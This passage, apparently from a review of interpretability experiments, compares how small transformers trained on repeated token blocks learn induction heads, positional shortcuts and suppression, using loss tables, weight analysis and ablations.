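If the models did as well as possible on the first block, their loss on the repeats was 0.57 to 0.68 nats per letter with smeared keys and 0.78 to 0.88 with two layers. Both ranges are roughly what a model would get by guessing evenly between two letters (0.69 nats), which it could do without any copying by ruling out four of six different letters. A sharp fixed-offset head could have come close to the minimum loss, but the models were trained with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and may have kept attention from becoming sharp.

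### A weakness found by reading the weights

The author predicted from the weights that the models would do badly on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC. Both the smeared-key and two-layer models had a loss of 2.31 on these sequences, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 on random sequences. On the repeats alone, the loss was probably higher than the 1.10 nats expected from guessing evenly among the three letters.

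Reading the weights helped uncover a failure that the average loss had hidden, but the failure isn't specific to suppression. An induction head that uses the latest earlier copy would also be wrong on every letter of these repeats. After the first A of a new block, it would match the second A of the previous block and predict B. After the second A, it would match the A just before it and predict A.

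However, the two mechanisms would cause different errors. Suppression mainly harms predictions where a letter follows itself, while matching also harms the prediction after each pair. Separate losses for these two kinds of prediction would be more informative than one average.

### Two similar scores, two different rules

The post's most informative experiment started with a 12-letter string made of two different blocks, such as XYZRST ABCDEF. One version then added two more copies of the first block, and the other added two more copies of the second. The author measured the loss on the 12 added letters.

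The table shows how many of those letters three simple rules would predict correctly, followed by the models' losses.

| | First block returns | Second block continues |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from 5 back | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Position map into the first block | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Match the latest earlier copy | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Loss, smeared keys | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Loss, two layers | 0.73 | 6.42 |

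A loss of 6.42 nats corresponds to giving the right letter a probability of about 1 in 600, far worse than guessing without the input. An induction head that could search the whole input would have found the letters of the second block and continued it. The two-layer model evidently copied from the first block instead, and its suppression of recent letters may have made the right answers even less likely.

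The simplest explanation is a position map. But the author also saw signs that the second-layer heads' attention depended on the output of a first-layer head. These second-layer heads might have matched letters only within the first six positions, which would have been enough in training. Testing the model with an out-of-order letter after the first block would distinguish between the two explanations.

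The smeared-key model doesn't fully fit the author's description either. If it only copied the letter 5 positions back, it would get six letters wrong when the first block returned. At about 3.26 nats each, these errors alone would bring the average loss to 1.6, but the measured loss was 0.99. Its heads may also have attended 11 positions back, which works equally well in training from the third block onward. They may instead have matched letters, which smeared keys allow within one layer. Matching would give similar results on both versions, and the model's results were fairly similar.

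So the one-layer model behaved more like an induction circuit than the two-layer model did, although their ordinary losses were close. Researchers could not have predicted this from the models' depth or average loss.

The author had correctly predicted which version each model would do better on, which makes the analysis more credible but doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that models with hierarchical attention patterns were likely to generalise hierarchically to unfamiliar inputs, even when ablation showed that they did not rely on those patterns.

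### Blocks of varying length

The June 2026 LessWrong post uses blocks of 16 to 48 tokens and a vocabulary of 256. It compares an ordinary one-layer model, a two-layer model, and a "recurrent" one-layer model in which one head reads the output of another.

The ordinary one-layer model's loss on the second half of each sequence started at about 5.7 nats, slightly above the 5.55 expected from uniform guessing. It stopped improving at 2.8 nats, which is equivalent to guessing among about 16 equally likely tokens. The model's induction score levelled off near 0.06. The author attributes both results to broad attention about one block back.

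That explanation seems incomplete. For a given query position, the correct source is at a different place for each of the 33 block lengths. If the lengths are equally common, a head that attends by position alone can give the latest correct source at most 1/33 of its attention, or about 0.03, on average. The reported score is twice that. Counting older matches as well would raise the limit, so the gap may partly reflect how the author calculated the score.

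The loss also seems too low for broad attention alone. If the tokens within a block are distinct, guessing among all of them would give a loss of about 3.4 nats. Attending evenly to positions 15 to 47 back would lower this only to about 3.3. The last 15 tokens can never be the answer, because the shortest block has 16, and ruling them out as well would lower the loss to about 2.6. The model may have learned some suppression, like the Alignment Forum models, though the attention maps show both heads attending about one block back rather than to recent tokens.

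The reader's objection that a model could infer the block length applies to the two successful models. The author replied that this shortcut "should look different" from token matching, which was why they had examined attention patterns, induction scores and ablations.

Attention patterns and induction scores alone can't resolve the objection, because a head that computes the repetition period attends to exactly the same positions as an induction head.

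The post contains better evidence for induction. In both successful models, the weights that determine attention favoured matches between identical tokens, which a model that inferred the period wouldn't need. When the author corrupted the retrieving head's keys, queries and values separately, corrupting the keys raised the loss most, as expected if the keys contain information about the previous token. An inferred period would more naturally affect the queries. Induction is therefore the most likely explanation for both models' success, though inputs with unequal gaps would have tested it more directly.

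The weights for copying looked suitable in all three models, including the ordinary one-layer model. That model had learned to raise the logit of whatever token it attended to, but it failed because it had not learned matching, the half of induction that finds the right token.

The recurrent model formed its induction head slightly earlier in training than the two-layer model. Whether it has one layer depends on how a layer is defined, since its two attention steps happen in sequence. The model doesn't contradict Sanford and colleagues' lower bound, which assumes that all heads in a layer work in parallel.

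In both successful models, the induction score peaked and then declined slightly while the loss kept falling. Between about 530 and 620 million training tokens, the two-layer model's score dipped and then rose sharply, and its loss fell almost to zero. How strong an induction circuit appears can therefore depend on when in training it is measured.

### What the comparison supports

The LessWrong post makes the strongest case for an induction circuit because it combines attention patterns with evidence from weights and interventions, and its results were similar across several random starts. The Alignment Forum post gives the best evidence of other solutions, since two models with similar losses made very different predictions on the same inputs. Mooraj's results show that a model can reach high accuracy without an obvious induction head, but they don't show what the model did instead.

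The training data may explain part of the difference. Both two-layer models trained with a fixed period lacked clear signs of general token matching, while the two-layer model trained on varied block lengths developed an induction head. This agrees with Kawata and colleagues' theory that variety in the data weakens positional solutions relative to matching. But the three projects also differ in vocabulary, sequence length, architecture and amount of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of variety. A more direct test would be to retrain Mooraj's model on blocks of 5 to 11 tokens, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the two versions' predictions on A B C D E F G H F.
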